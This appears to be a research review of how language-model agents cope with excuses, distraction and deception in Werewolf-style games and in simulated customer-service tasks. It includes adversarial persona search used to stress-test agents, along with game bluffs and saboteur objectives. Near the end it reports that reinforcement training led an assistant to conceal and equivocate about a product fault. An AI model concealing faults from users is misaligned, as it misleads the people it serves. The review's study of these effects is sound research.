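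To notice that Mara broke her promise, Petra has to recall whom Mara said she would vote for before she voted for Ines, which is the harder kind of question. If she can't, she will be no more suspicious of Mara than before, and a researcher might conclude that she accepted the excuse. An experiment on excuses should therefore ask agents what Mara promised as well as how suspicious they are. The records averaged nearly 139,000 tokens, much longer than most games, so agents in a short game would probably do better.

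### Customers who digress, hurry or leave things out

Sometimes the irrelevant text comes from the person an agent is trying to help. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who asked for services that don't exist, digressed, lost patience, or sent incomplete messages such as "I want to res". The agents had to make bookings or handle airline and retail requests.

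The digressing customers most resemble players who chat at the table. One asks for a train booking and then asks where to go first on the trip. If the agent ignores such a remark, the customer complains, and the complaint can replace the customer's next useful message, so the agent may lose a turn. In Werewolf, answering chatter can also put an agent at a disadvantage, especially when each player has only four messages a day, as in Tanaka and colleagues' game.

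This design tests agents more fairly than telling a model to be unhelpful would. A program tracks which details the customer has supplied and makes sure the customer supplies the rest. If a check at the end finds something missing, the researchers run the conversation again. Missing information is therefore unlikely to explain an agent's failure.

Shim and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 235B, and found that difficult customers significantly reduced their success. Digressions and impatience mainly disrupted the conversation, while incomplete messages and impossible requests led the models to use their tools badly. Small models trained only on cooperative customers improved much less with difficult ones.

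A smaller experiment separates anger from vagueness. *ECom-Bench* (2025) used GPT-4o as a customer-service agent and varied three traits of the simulated customer.

| Customer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Calm, patient and clear | 58.3% |
| Angry, but patient and clear | 55.0% |
| Impatient, but calm and clear | 48.1% |
| Vague, but calm and patient | 45.0% |
| Angry, impatient and vague | 40.0% |

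Vagueness did more harm than anger, as expected if missing details hinder agents more than a hostile tone does. Li and colleagues likewise found no reliable effect of blunt speech in Werewolf replays that kept the content of each message fixed. But *ECom-Bench* used only 20 tasks, chosen because the customer's persona strongly affected them. Its figures probably overstate the usual effect, and the order of the traits is uncertain.

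### Separating a difficult customer from an impossible task

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2025) introduced τ-Trait, a set of tests in which simulated customers with different traits deal with airlines, shops, telecoms companies and telehealth services. A customer who is supposed to be confused can easily give the wrong date or forget what they wanted, and then even a perfect agent may fail.

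In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked 872 τ-Trait conversations and found that the simulated customer had made an error critical to the task in 244 of them (28%). Some of these errors may not have made the agent fail, but they are common enough that a lower τ-Trait score doesn't necessarily reflect a weakness in the agent.

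Xie and colleagues developed TIPER, a method for finding customer personas that make a task harder but not impossible. It starts with an ordinary customer and records where the agent fails. A second model reads these conversations and rewrites the persona to expose the weakness further, for instance by changing how the customer supplies information. TIPER rejects a new persona if customer errors cause too many of the agent's failures. After several rounds, the researchers choose the most damaging persona and test it on new tasks.

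These personas lowered GPT-5.4's average score in all twelve settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. The score fell from 89.9% to 56.2% in mathematics and from 81.5% to 56.2% in telecoms support. Across seven agents and four kinds of task, the median loss was 22.9 points. In the comparison with other methods, the customer made a critical error in at most 2.5% of the failures, so most of the loss seems to reflect the agents' own weaknesses.

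The losses are close to a worst case, because the method searches for whatever most harms a particular agent's performance. They don't indicate how often real people behave like this. The same search lowered GPT-5.4's mathematics score by 33.7 points but GLM-5.2's by only 0.8. In a Werewolf game with agents running on different models, a rambling player might therefore badly disrupt some agents and barely affect others.

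Ordinary simulated customers may instead be too easy to deal with. *TRACER* (2026) asked people why simulated users seemed artificial. They often complained that users played by Gemini and Doubao models gave too much information at once. The study concludes that simulators still struggle to imitate people who say too little or don't cooperate. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ran 2,000 simulated conversations between parties with partly conflicting goals, then repeated the study with human participants. The simulations reproduced personality types fairly well but may have missed how strongly people react to an AI's visible characteristics. Tests with simulated players might similarly underestimate how strongly human players would react to an agent that ignores their chatter.

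### When a rival gains from the distraction

Most of these tests have a known answer or a clear task, and the researchers try to ensure that the distractors don't change it. In Werewolf, a villager can't be sure at the time which messages matter. If Jonas answers a question about his vote with a recipe, the recipe is irrelevant, but posting it may be evidence that he is avoiding the question. An agent trained to discard everything off topic could miss this.

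The simulated customers also wanted the agent to succeed, even when they were rude or confused. A wolf wants Petra to fail. Suppose that she normally votes for a wolf 60% of the time, but a long digression makes her lose track and vote at random on one day in four. A random vote would hit one of the two wolves among the six other players a third of the time, so her overall rate falls to

$$0.75\times0.60+0.25\times\tfrac13\approx0.53$$

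These invented figures show how wolves could benefit without persuading her of anything. The wolves would lose less from the same digression because they already know who is on their side. A villager who rambled innocently would do the same damage, so the harm alone wouldn't identify the speaker as a wolf.

The customer-service tests usually have only one customer, whereas a game has several speakers. The test results therefore can't show whether another player would help Petra recover by summarizing the discussion or make things worse by joining in the chatter.

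Researchers could measure distraction in a game by replaying a saved day with a long recipe added to the chat. If the program posted the recipe as an announcement, Petra would have no reason to hold it against any player. If villagers then voted for wolves less often than in replays without the recipe, the drop would be due to distraction. In other replays, Jonas could post the same recipe. Any extra votes against him would show how far agents also treated it as a reason to suspect him.

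## Players who want to look suspicious, and other hidden motives

Some versions of Werewolf include a Jester, who belongs to neither side and wins only if the group votes them out. In these versions, a clumsy lie or a feeble excuse may be bait. If Jonas posts a recipe to avoid a question, he presumably hopes nobody will notice, but a Jester might do the same to draw suspicion.

### A player who wins by being voted out

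*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester to the program that Agarwal and colleagues had built for *WOLF*. If the group votes the Jester out, the Jester wins at once and everyone else loses. The other nine players were six villagers, a doctor and two wolves. Mittal removed the seer, so the village side had to rely mostly on how players talked and voted.

In ordinary Werewolf, a model can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, whatever the reason for that player's odd behavior. The Jester makes this risky because it wants to look suspicious. On the first day, the agents' average suspicion scores were 0.72 for Jesters, 0.70 for wolves and 0.31 for villagers. Wolves can deal with the Jester more easily than villagers can, because a wolf knows its partner. If anyone else looks very guilty, that player is either the Jester or on the village side, and the wolf has good reason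 to vote for someone else.

Mittal ran 60 games with three models that are now old, with one model playing all ten roles in each game. In half the games, the Jester also received lessons that the same model had written after earlier games. Each row of the table covers ten games.

| Model | Lessons | Jester won | Village won | Wolves won | Jester voted out on day 1 with wolves' help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
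| GPT-4.1 | No | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The paper's abstract gives the Jester's win rate as 60–70%, but only four of the six rows fall in that range. Overall, Jesters won 33 of the 60 games and wolves won 5. GPT-4.1's groups voted the Jester out on the first day in 13 of 20 games. The last column leaves out votes in which the wolves took no part, so the true first-day totals for the other two models may be higher.

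A warning in the prompt did not prevent this. The villagers, doctor and wolves all had instructions not to vote a player out just for looking suspicious, because that player might be the Jester. The warning may still have helped a little, but all the reported games included it, so its effect can't be measured. The study also can't show whether stronger models would do better. Of the models tested, GPT-4.1 voted most closely in line with its own suspicion scores, and its wolves were the most likely to vote for the Jester.

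In a control experiment, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager. GPT-4.1's village side then won all 11 games, compared with about 35% of similar games with a Jester, so its villagers could find wolves when no one was trying to look suspicious. But since the wolves lost every game without a Jester, the Jester cannot be the main reason they did so badly in the other games.

The better evidence suggests that the lessons helped GPT-4.1's Jester, although the abstract reports that they hurt it. The abstract's claim is based on a drop from seven wins to six in the main games, where the Jester always had the same name. When Mittal shuffled the roles and ran more games, GPT-4.1's Jester won 20 of 32 without lessons and 28 of 30 with them.

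### How much of this is poor reasoning

Villagers could understand the Jester's motive completely and still often lose to the Jester for lack of evidence. Mittal therefore goes too far, in the villagers' case, by treating the Jester's win rate as a direct measure of failure to reason about other players' motives. Suppose the villagers identify the two wolves and the Jester as the three odd players but can't tell which is which. To win, they must vote out both wolves before the Jester. If they choose among the three at random, they do this only a third of the time, so the Jester wins two games in three unless the wolves kill the Jester first. That is about the win rate in the four rows where the Jester did best.

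The transcripts may still have contained some evidence of who the Jester was. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read them and guess each player's role, and it identified the Jester 25% of the time. Mittal treats this as no better than chance because there are four roles. But only one player in ten is the Jester, so randomly assigning the actual mix of roles to players would identify the Jester about 10% of the time. How far 25% beats chance depends on how often DeepSeek guessed "Jester".

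The wolves' votes are harder to defend, since wolves could rule out their own partner. Mittal also counts killing the Jester at night as self-sabotage, though that kill may be sensible. The wolves give up a chance to kill a villager but remove someone who could end the game the next day.

With GPT-4.1, these killings may have been the main reason the Jester lost. The Jester won all 13 games in which it spoke on the first day and lost the 7 in which it didn't. The paper attributes the losses to the Jester bidding too low to get a turn to speak. But the wolves killed the Jester at night in at least six of those seven games, and a Jester killed on the first night would also leave no messages.

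The paper's claim that wolves soon recognize their mistake has a similar problem. The share of GPT-4.1 wolves voting for the Jester fell from 60% on the first day to zero two days later, probably because most wolves no longer had a Jester to vote for. A successful vote against the Jester ends the game, and in most of the remaining games the Jester was already dead.

### Agents with a private objective

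Everyone in Mittal's games knew that one player wanted to be voted out. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, tested motives that the other players had no reason to expect. They used ordinary eight-player Werewolf and changed one player's private objective but not its role. A "benevolent" player wanted its own team to win, an "individualistic" one wanted only to survive, and a "malevolent" one wanted its own team to lose.

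The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective, using Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. Players had random four-character names, which avoids name effects like those in Mini-Mafia.

When everyone played for their own team, the village side won about 71% of games. One individualistic player on that side lowered its win rate by an average of 13.75 percentage points, though only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant. A malevolent player lowered it significantly in all twelve. Malevolent seers lowered it the most, by up to 57 points, because they could build trust with real findings before inventing false ones.

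Individualistic players, who cared only about survival, also shared less. Seers with the normal objective revealed their role or a finding in 53% of their messages, compared with 37% for individualistic seers and 45% for malevolent ones. These rates are approximate because the researchers estimated them by counting characteristic phrases. Individualistic doctors protected themselves much more often, with the rate rising from 5.7% to 38.0% for Qwen and from 15.3% to 70.3% for Gemma. Even so, individualistic players did not survive significantly longer.

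A malevolent player's votes changed markedly. Votes are secret in this game, though, and the other players voted against the saboteur about as often as before. Twice a day, the researchers asked the loyal players whether anyone was a "Rogue" with an abnormal objective. More than 90% of the time, they answered that nobody was.

Fauchard and colleagues also compared the agents' private reasoning with their public messages. The reasoning fell into separate groups by the agent's objective, while the messages overlapped. The reasoning separated partly because agents often restate their instructions when they reason, as in one printed example that begins, "My sole objective is survival." A careful listener might notice more than the overlap in messages suggests, because the comparison measures how similar messages are in general. A seer's false claim to have found a wolf looks much like a true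 one, but checking it against later events might still expose it.

Mittal's doctors protected themselves on 105 of 112 nights while playing for the village, so self-protection alone doesn't show that a doctor is selfish. With its normal objective, Llama 3.3 70B protected itself 13.6% of the time in Fauchard and colleagues' games and on 37 of 41 nights in Mittal's. Mittal's game had no seer, who is the obvious person to protect, and the prompts also differed, so behaviour that is normal in one version of the game can be unusual in another.

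Two of the printed examples involve silence. In one, a player challenges a wolf for being quiet. The wolf privately plans to match the group's caution to look like a typical villager, and then cast doubt on the players leading the discussion. In the other, an individualistic seer has identified a wolf but decides to stay vague to avoid becoming a target. The wolf and the seer could both say they wanted to be careful, and both would be hiding something.

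### Bluffing in Blood on the Clocktower

Newer models can plan much more elaborate deceptions. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 running 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf. The evil players know one another, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players try to execute the Demon in a daytime vote. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, every player has a unique role with special abilities, and dead players can keep talking. In each of Patel's games, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team.

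OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It finished about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. These are Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-430/400}}\approx 0.92$$

Patel writes that Astra wins about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6. The rating formula gives the same figure, so he may have calculated it rather than counted wins.

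In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon falsely claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. An evil teammate, whose power didn't depend on staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did so, and the group executed the teammate. A good player who could learn an executed player's role then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

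The good players were right that the accusation was true, but they gave too little weight to what the Demon could gain by making it. In Yang and colleagues' Werewolf games, wolves named their partner only about one time in ten. At the accusation rates in those games, correctly accusing a wolf would lower the probability that the accuser is also a wolf from 33% to 7%. If wolves learned to accuse their partner half the time, that probability would fall only to 27%.

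Patel also describes a reasoning failure by Opus 4.6, which was playing the good team against Opus 5.5. One good player was the Saint, and the evil team wins immediately if the group executes the Saint. The group had correctly identified the Demon, but one evil player had the power to become the new Demon if the old one died. She joined in the accusations and proposed that if the game continued after this execution, the group should conclude that the Saint was lying and execute him next. The Saint called this a "fair deal".

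It was a bad test, because the game would also continue if the executed player was the Demon and someone inherited the role. The game continuing would therefore reveal very little about whether the Saint was telling the truth. The Saint was sure he had found the Demon and seems not to have considered who would benefit if the game went on anyway.

Patel chose plays that had impressed him, so these examples are better evidence of what the models can do than of how often they do it. He is a commentator and did not run his matches as a controlled study. He did not replay the same game without a bluff to isolate its effect, and each model's rating combines its skill at lying, detecting lies and working with copies of itself.

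Such ratings can be uncertain. In the separate, undated ranking at Clocktower Radio, the top model, Kimi K2.6, had a margin of error of 105 points after 34 matches. If Astra's and Opus 4.6's ratings each had a margin of about 100 points, Astra's expected win rate would be between roughly 84% and 96%, so its lead would still be clear. A single rating also does not show differences between teams, such as MiMo-V2.5-Pro winning 88% of its games on the good team but 58% on the evil team in the Clocktower Radio ranking.

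Patel's results are recent but already incomplete. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after his post, according to Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026).

An older ranking covers Werewolf itself. On 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held its top two places in Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform where models compete in games. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, writes that the two models can spot inconsistencies between what players claim and how they vote. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models and set up the platform with Kaggle. Mara's broken promise is an inconsistency of this kind, but Petra could notice it and still not know whether Mara is a confused villager, a wolf or a Jester.

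### What each role would gain from an excuse

Petra can make some progress by asking what Mara would gain from her excuse in each role. Suppose they are playing Mittal's ten-player game.

| Mara's role | What she wants | The excuse she might give |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | To stop the group from wasting a vote on her | A plausible explanation, whether or not it is true |
| Wolf | To survive and remain trusted | The same plausible explanation |
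| Jester | To be voted out | An explanation that falls apart, such as a meeting at a time when she was posting messages |

A plausible excuse still does little to separate a villager from a wolf, but an obviously bad one suits the Jester. Suppose villagers would give one with probability 0.1, wolves with probability 0.2 and Jesters with probability 0.6 (all invented figures, with the doctor counted as a villager). Petra is a villager, so the other nine players are two wolves, one Jester and six players on her own side. After a bad excuse,

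$$P(\text{Jester}\mid\text{bad excuse})=\frac{1\times0.6}{1\times0.6+2\times0.2+6\times0.1}\approx0.38$$

The probability that Mara is on Petra's side falls from 67% to 38%. The probability that she is a wolf rises only from 22% to 25%, while the probability that she is the Jester rises from 11% to 38%. Petra should therefore become more suspicious of Mara but less willing to vote her out.

A single suspicion score can't capture this response. Yang and colleagues' scale, for example, runs from village-side to wolf-side, so it can't represent a Jester. A researcher would need to ask agents about each role separately, and it would also help to show them the same transcript with and without a Jester in the rules. An agent that considers motives should be more reluctant to vote for Mara when a Jester might be present, while one that only follows cues would vote the same way in both versions.

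A wolf should be even more careful about voting against Mara. It knows she isn't its partner, so she must be either the Jester or one of the seven village-side players. With the same invented rates, there is a 46% chance that she is the Jester, so joining the vote against her could easily lose the wolf the game. In ordinary Werewolf, the same wolf would gladly help remove her.

Players can also exploit this reasoning. If villagers start to spare anyone with a terrible excuse, a wolf has a reason to give one and pass for the Jester. If wolves did this as often as Jesters, with probability 0.6, there would be a 50% chance that Mara is a wolf and a 25% chance that she is the Jester. Petra would again have a good reason to vote for her, even though Mara's excuse was the same.

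## Ways to make agents harder to mislead in social deduction games

A wolf can copy any excuse a villager might give, or even a terrible one that a Jester might give. Votes and other actions are harder to fake because they help or harm someone regardless of how the player later explains them. An agent might therefore be harder to mislead if it based its beliefs on what players did and let their explanations change those beliefs only slightly.

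### Beliefs that talk can only nudge

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, built an agent called GRAIL that works this way in Avalon. Their version has four good players and two evil players, and the evil players know each other. A leader proposes a party for a mission, and the players discuss it and vote on it publicly. If they approve the party, its members secretly choose success or failure, and the mission fails if any of them chooses failure. The good side needs three successes out of five missions to win. GRAIL always plays on the good side.

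A probability model uses the parties, votes and mission results so far to estimate how likely each player is to be evil. It is a factor graph, a network that links uncertain quantities through rules and probabilities. One rule is that exactly two players are evil. The probabilities come from a small neural network trained on the moves, but not the chat, of more than 100,000 past games.

Language models can be poor at working out players' roles from mission results. Suppose two of five players are evil, and two missions fail, one with Alice and Bob and the other with Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain one of the evil players, so the fifth player, Eve, is good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters failed to infer this.

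GRAIL limits how much chat can change its estimate that a player is evil. Its language model writes messages, reads the chat and judges whether each player now seems more likely to be evil, less likely, or neither. The program then sets the player's starting probability of being evil to 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5 accordingly, and the graph combines this with the recorded events. The researchers keep β near zero early in the game and raise it later, and they tested values from 0.05 to 0.25. At 0.05, a judgement of "less likely" multiplies the odds that a player is evil by 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. At 0.25, it divides them by 3, however persuasive the player's excuse.

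### A failed mission and an excuse

Suppose Petra is a good player in a game with Mara, Tomas, Jonas, Ines and Viktor. Two of the other five are evil, so there are ten possible pairs, and each of the five starts with a 40% chance of being evil. Mara and Tomas go on the first mission, and it fails. This example assumes that an evil player on a mission chooses failure with probability 0.7, as in an example the researchers use, and that a good player never does.

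The failure rules out the three pairs that include neither Mara nor Tomas. Six pairs include one of them, and each of these would produce a failure with probability 0.7. If both are evil, the probability is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. Mara belongs to three of the six pairs and to the last one, so

$$P(\text{Mara is evil})=\frac{3\times0.7+0.91}{6\times0.7+0.91}\approx0.59$$

Mara now says, "Sorry, I was in a meeting and pressed the wrong button." The table shows the probability that she is evil if the language model believes her, and the probability if she then goes on a second mission with Jonas and Ines that also fails.

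| Recorded events | No excuse | Believed excuse, β = 0.05 | Believed excuse, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed mission | 59% | 54% | 32% |
| Two failed missions | 71% | 67% | 45% |

After the first mission, GRAIL approves a party only if it rates every member as more likely to be good than evil. The excuse gets Mara onto another mission only with the high β, and GRAIL then rates her as more likely to be good than it did before the failure. The limit on β therefore reduces the harm a false excuse can do but doesn't guarantee a sensible response. Recorded failures add up, but repeating the excuse gains Mara little because the program sets the starting probability afresh each time. These figures are only an illustration, since GRAIL learns its probabilities from past games and combines them approximately.

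If Mara pressed the wrong button, the failure is no evidence against Tomas either. But this simple model can't represent an accident, so lowering Mara's probability raises Tomas's, from 59% to 62% at β = 0.05. Even if the language model rates both as more trustworthy, each stays at about 58%, because the simple model assumes one of them failed the mission on purpose. GRAIL's neural network might lower both probabilities if its training games included such accidents.

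Distrusting an honest player is especially harmful in this game. The third and fifth missions need four members, and there are only four good players, so the only four-member party without an evil player includes Mara. The good side lost the first mission, so it must win three of the remaining four, including at least one of the larger ones. Unless an evil player lets one of those succeed, the good side needs the party with all four good players, and an agent that never trusts Mara again will keep rejecting it.

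### How GRAIL did against models and people

With GPT-4.1 as its language model, GRAIL won 60 of 80 games against four kinds of evil team. The full DeepSeek-R1 model did about as well against the same opponents, winning 57 of 80. GRAIL used roughly 4,000 output tokens per game, compared with 45,000 for the reasoning agents.

In games between agents, GRAIL with the small Llama 3.1 8B still won 75% of the time when Rahimirad and colleagues removed the language model's influence on its beliefs, so that they no longer drew on the chat. The full version did better at every model size. Raising β, the weight given to the language model's reading of the conversation, from 0.05 to 0.25 reduced the accuracy of the 8B version's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76, while the 405-billion-parameter version's accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. A small model's reading therefore seems to help only if it gets little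 weight.

The large Llama model won less often than the 70-billion-parameter version when it played without the graph. The researchers attributed this to its good players going along with requests from evil players, such as "I should be in the party."

In the human study, three agents and one person played the good side against two people, who didn't know that any of the players were AI. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with OpenAI's o4-mini (p = 0.054). The human players were student volunteers. o4-mini was a fairly weak comparison, since it had won only about 40% of its games against models, but it was used because the DeepSeek service was unreliable. The chat also changed GRAIL's beliefs more in these games, so ignoring it would probably hurt its play more against people.

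Adding one GRAIL agent to a team of weaker agents helps little. A GRAIL agent with three weaker teammates won 23% of games, compared with 20% for four of the weaker agents and 68% for four GRAIL agents. GRAIL is also unpersuasive, and it still says false things even though it keeps its beliefs in a graph. When GRAIL used the 8-billion-parameter model, a quarter of its messages contradicted the game's record.

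GRAIL estimates who is evil but not what a player hopes to achieve by talking. *AVCORP* (2026) gives another Avalon agent some ability to infer this. Its investigator assigns each player a level of suspicion and, for strongly suspected players, also infers what they think others believe. For example, it infers that one suspect expects staying ambiguous to delay an accusation. This could help an agent consider why Mara is making an excuse, though a wrong guess about her motives would make an honest excuse look more suspicious.

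### External beliefs in Werewolf

Avalon suits this approach because failed missions are strong evidence. Werewolf players have less evidence, but in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a similar record in a nine-player game. After each claim, vote or death, a program updates every agent's estimates of the others' roles. The size of each update depends on the type of event and how credible the observing agent finds its source. An excuse might not count as an event, but if it preserved Mara's credibility, her later claims would carry more weight.

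The village side won 39% of 200 games when agents could see these estimates and 20.5% when they couldn't. Gao and colleagues describe the mechanism as unresolved. The agents' actions matched the program's top recommendation only 21% of the time. The village side won 31.3% of games when only the wolves saw the estimates, and 25.3% when only the village side saw them. The comparison prompt kept its structure for using beliefs but had the beliefs removed, which may have made those agents play worse than they would have with an ordinary prompt.

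When agents were told more firmly to follow the estimates, the village side won 36% of 80 games, compared with 41% under the gentler instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimates were often nearly equal for several suspects, and telling agents to follow the highest one can't make it more reliable.

### Training a model to win

Another option is to train the model itself. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games from SocialGym, including Werewolf. They first fine-tuned it on turns from games that stronger models had won, then used reinforcement learning. They had the model play each starting position eight times against Gemma 3 27B and adjusted it towards the choices it made in the games that earned higher rewards than the others.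 The reward depended mainly on whether the model's side won, with a penalty for unreadable actions.

The next table shows how often Qwen3-4B beat Gemma 3 27B, including in three games that weren't part of the training.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Trained games | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 39% |
| Strategy playbook in the prompt | 42% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning | 57% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |

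A playbook that GPT-5 wrote from records of the untrained model's games added about 6 points on average. Fine-tuning helped only in the games the model was trained on.

The 81% is well supported, since a second run reached 81.4% and all ten runs with a lighter method also improved on the trained games. The 54% is much less certain. It comes from the point in the main run where the model did best on the other games. At the same point, the second run won only 38.1% of them, slightly less than the fine-tuned model. The lighter runs' final scores, rather than their best ones, averaged 45.8% on those games. Training the main run for longer raised its score on the trained games to 85.6% but lowered its score on the others to 44.7%.

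Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had less success when they rewarded only winning. In Werewolf, their average reward peaked at about 0.88 and finished at 0.38. Rewarding a model for working out the hidden roles gave steadier results and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. The Avalon gain is less impressive than it looks, because about 60% of Avalon players are good, so calling everyone good would already beat 55%. Some of the runs were unfinished. The two studies used different models, games and training methods, so it is hard to tell why rewarding wins worked better in one of them.

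### Whether winners are harder to mislead

Training made Qwen3-4B better at finding hidden opponents. On the majority side, it voted for a hidden player 82% of the time in the games it was trained on, compared with 63% after fine-tuning, and 64% of the time in games it wasn't trained on, compared with 47%. Its majority-side win rate also rose from 41% to 57% against Qwen3.8-27B, a model it hadn't played against in training.

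But much of the improvement in Werewolf came from coordination. Seers announced their findings more often, and villagers voted together. All the villagers voted for the same wolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, compared with 15 of 60 after fine-tuning. They won 36 of those 37 games. Sharing a seer's finding is good play, but it's a different skill from spotting a false claim.

Sometimes the villagers just copied another player. In one game, the seer said that two players were pushing to target Shirley and that this felt suspicious. The other three villagers repeated this almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. They removed a wolf because the seer happened to be right. The same habit could help a wolf that learned to speak first and sound like a seer. Comparing the trained and untrained models on Yang and colleagues' ratings would be a better test, because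 it would show whether training weakens the effect of accusations from trusted wolves.

The same training also improved deception, but only against the opponent the model trained with. Hidden players' win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. Hidden players also accused someone they knew to be innocent in more of their speeches (34%, up from 22%) and stated a known falsehood about the game in fewer (8%, down from 13%). He and colleagues conclude that the model learned to prefer accusations that can't be refuted from the game's record. None of their labels covers excuses, but an excuse such as a meeting is equally hard to refute, so a model trained like this might well learn to use one.

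The same shift appeared to occur outside games. AI-LieDar tests an assistant that has a reason to hide bad news, such as a product fault. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of dialogues after fine-tuning to 31% after the longest training, while partial lies, which include concealing and equivocating, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful dialogues did not change significantly.

### Summaries that forget the contradiction

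A cheaper defence is to shorten what the agent reads. Old conversations made every model in *Lost in the Noise* less accurate, so removing small talk might help. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for the 2024 AIWolfDial contest that uses this approach. At the end of each game day, a language model summarizes what each player claimed, whom they suspected and why. On later days the agent reads these summaries instead of the full transcript, which saves money and removes greetings and repetition.

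The only evidence that this works is one five-player game between copies of the system, which used GPT-4 Turbo for most of the text. The researchers report no win rates and no games without summaries for comparison. They point out that on the second day, a villager remembers that Agent 1 is the seer. This memory is consistent with the first day but false, because Agent 1 was the "possessed", a human on the wolf's side, and had lied about being the seer. The group had voted out the true seer the day before.

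The same game contains a persona cue that no player used. The researchers wrote one persona for the two villagers and the seer, who all spoke like a king. The wolf had a different persona and talked like a cheerful teenage footballer, while the possessed player had a third and stammered. Anyone who had seen a few of these games could have identified the wolf by his slang. One villager did vote for the possessed player, but the other helped to vote out the seer, even though the seer also spoke like a king.

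A summary of Mara's excuse can mislead by omission. An accurate summary of her day might be "Mara said she would vote for Tomas, voted for Ines, and later blamed a meeting." A shorter one might be "Mara was distracted by a meeting and voted for Ines." The shorter one contains nothing false, but it omits the promise that made the vote suspicious, so Petra would stop holding the vote against Mara, just as if she had believed the excuse.

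Tanaka and colleagues ask the model to include contradictory statements, but Mara's contradiction is between a statement and a vote. The game history they describe giving the agent includes who was voted out, but they don't mention who voted for whom. After a tie, Mara's vote might not appear in it at all. The model also has to choose what to include before the game is over, and a promise about tomorrow's vote can look like small talk until the speaker breaks it. A safer design would have the program keep an exact list of promises and votes, as GRAIL does with parties and missions, and summarize only the rest.

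### When honest players pay for suspicion

All these methods can make an agent too suspicious, and a high rate of catching liars can hide this, since an agent that accuses everyone will catch every liar. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in early training runs with a DeepSeek model, where their reward could improve detection of evil players while reducing accuracy about good ones.

Witches' use of poison in Gao and colleagues' games gives a rough measure of the damage. Without the external beliefs, witches used the poison in 29 of 200 games and killed someone on their own side 22 times. A witch choosing at random among the other eight players would be wrong 62.5% of the time, so their 76% error rate was no better than guessing. With the beliefs, witches used the poison only 11 times and killed 4 players on their own side. They killed seven wolves in both conditions, so the extra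 poisonings gained them nothing. The numbers are small, but the difference in error rates is statistically significant (p = 0.03).

An honest player can also look strange for a good reason. In one of He and colleagues' games, four citizens know a secret word, and a "Chameleon" who doesn't know it has to blend in. The clues were "wool", "south", "fiber", "soft" and "wool" again. The other players decided that "south", given by a citizen named Laura, didn't fit. The Chameleon, who had copied another player's clue, joined in the accusation, and all five players voted for Laura, apparently including Laura herself. The paper doesn't print the secret word, but Laura's clue made sense if the word was "cotton".

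Honest lapses may become more common as models improve at winning. In games outside its training set, Qwen3-4B produced unreadable actions 0.6% of the time after fine-tuning and 5.9% after reinforcement learning. The program treats these as no action, so a player on either side who seems to have missed a turn may have a real technical excuse.

Suppose Petra, a villager, thinks there is a 60% chance that Jonas is a wolf. Mara makes an excuse that wolves and villagers make equally often, so her chance of being a wolf stays at 33%. If Petra treats the excuse as a confession and votes for Mara instead of Jonas, she cuts her chance of voting for a wolf from 60% to 33%.

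In Mara's original Werewolf game, one such mistake could be enough for the villagers to lose. The first vote was a tie, so all seven players were still in the game. If the wolves kill a villager that night, two wolves and four villagers remain. If the group then votes out Mara, and she was a villager who was just distracted, three villagers remain and the wolves need only one more kill to make up half the players and win.
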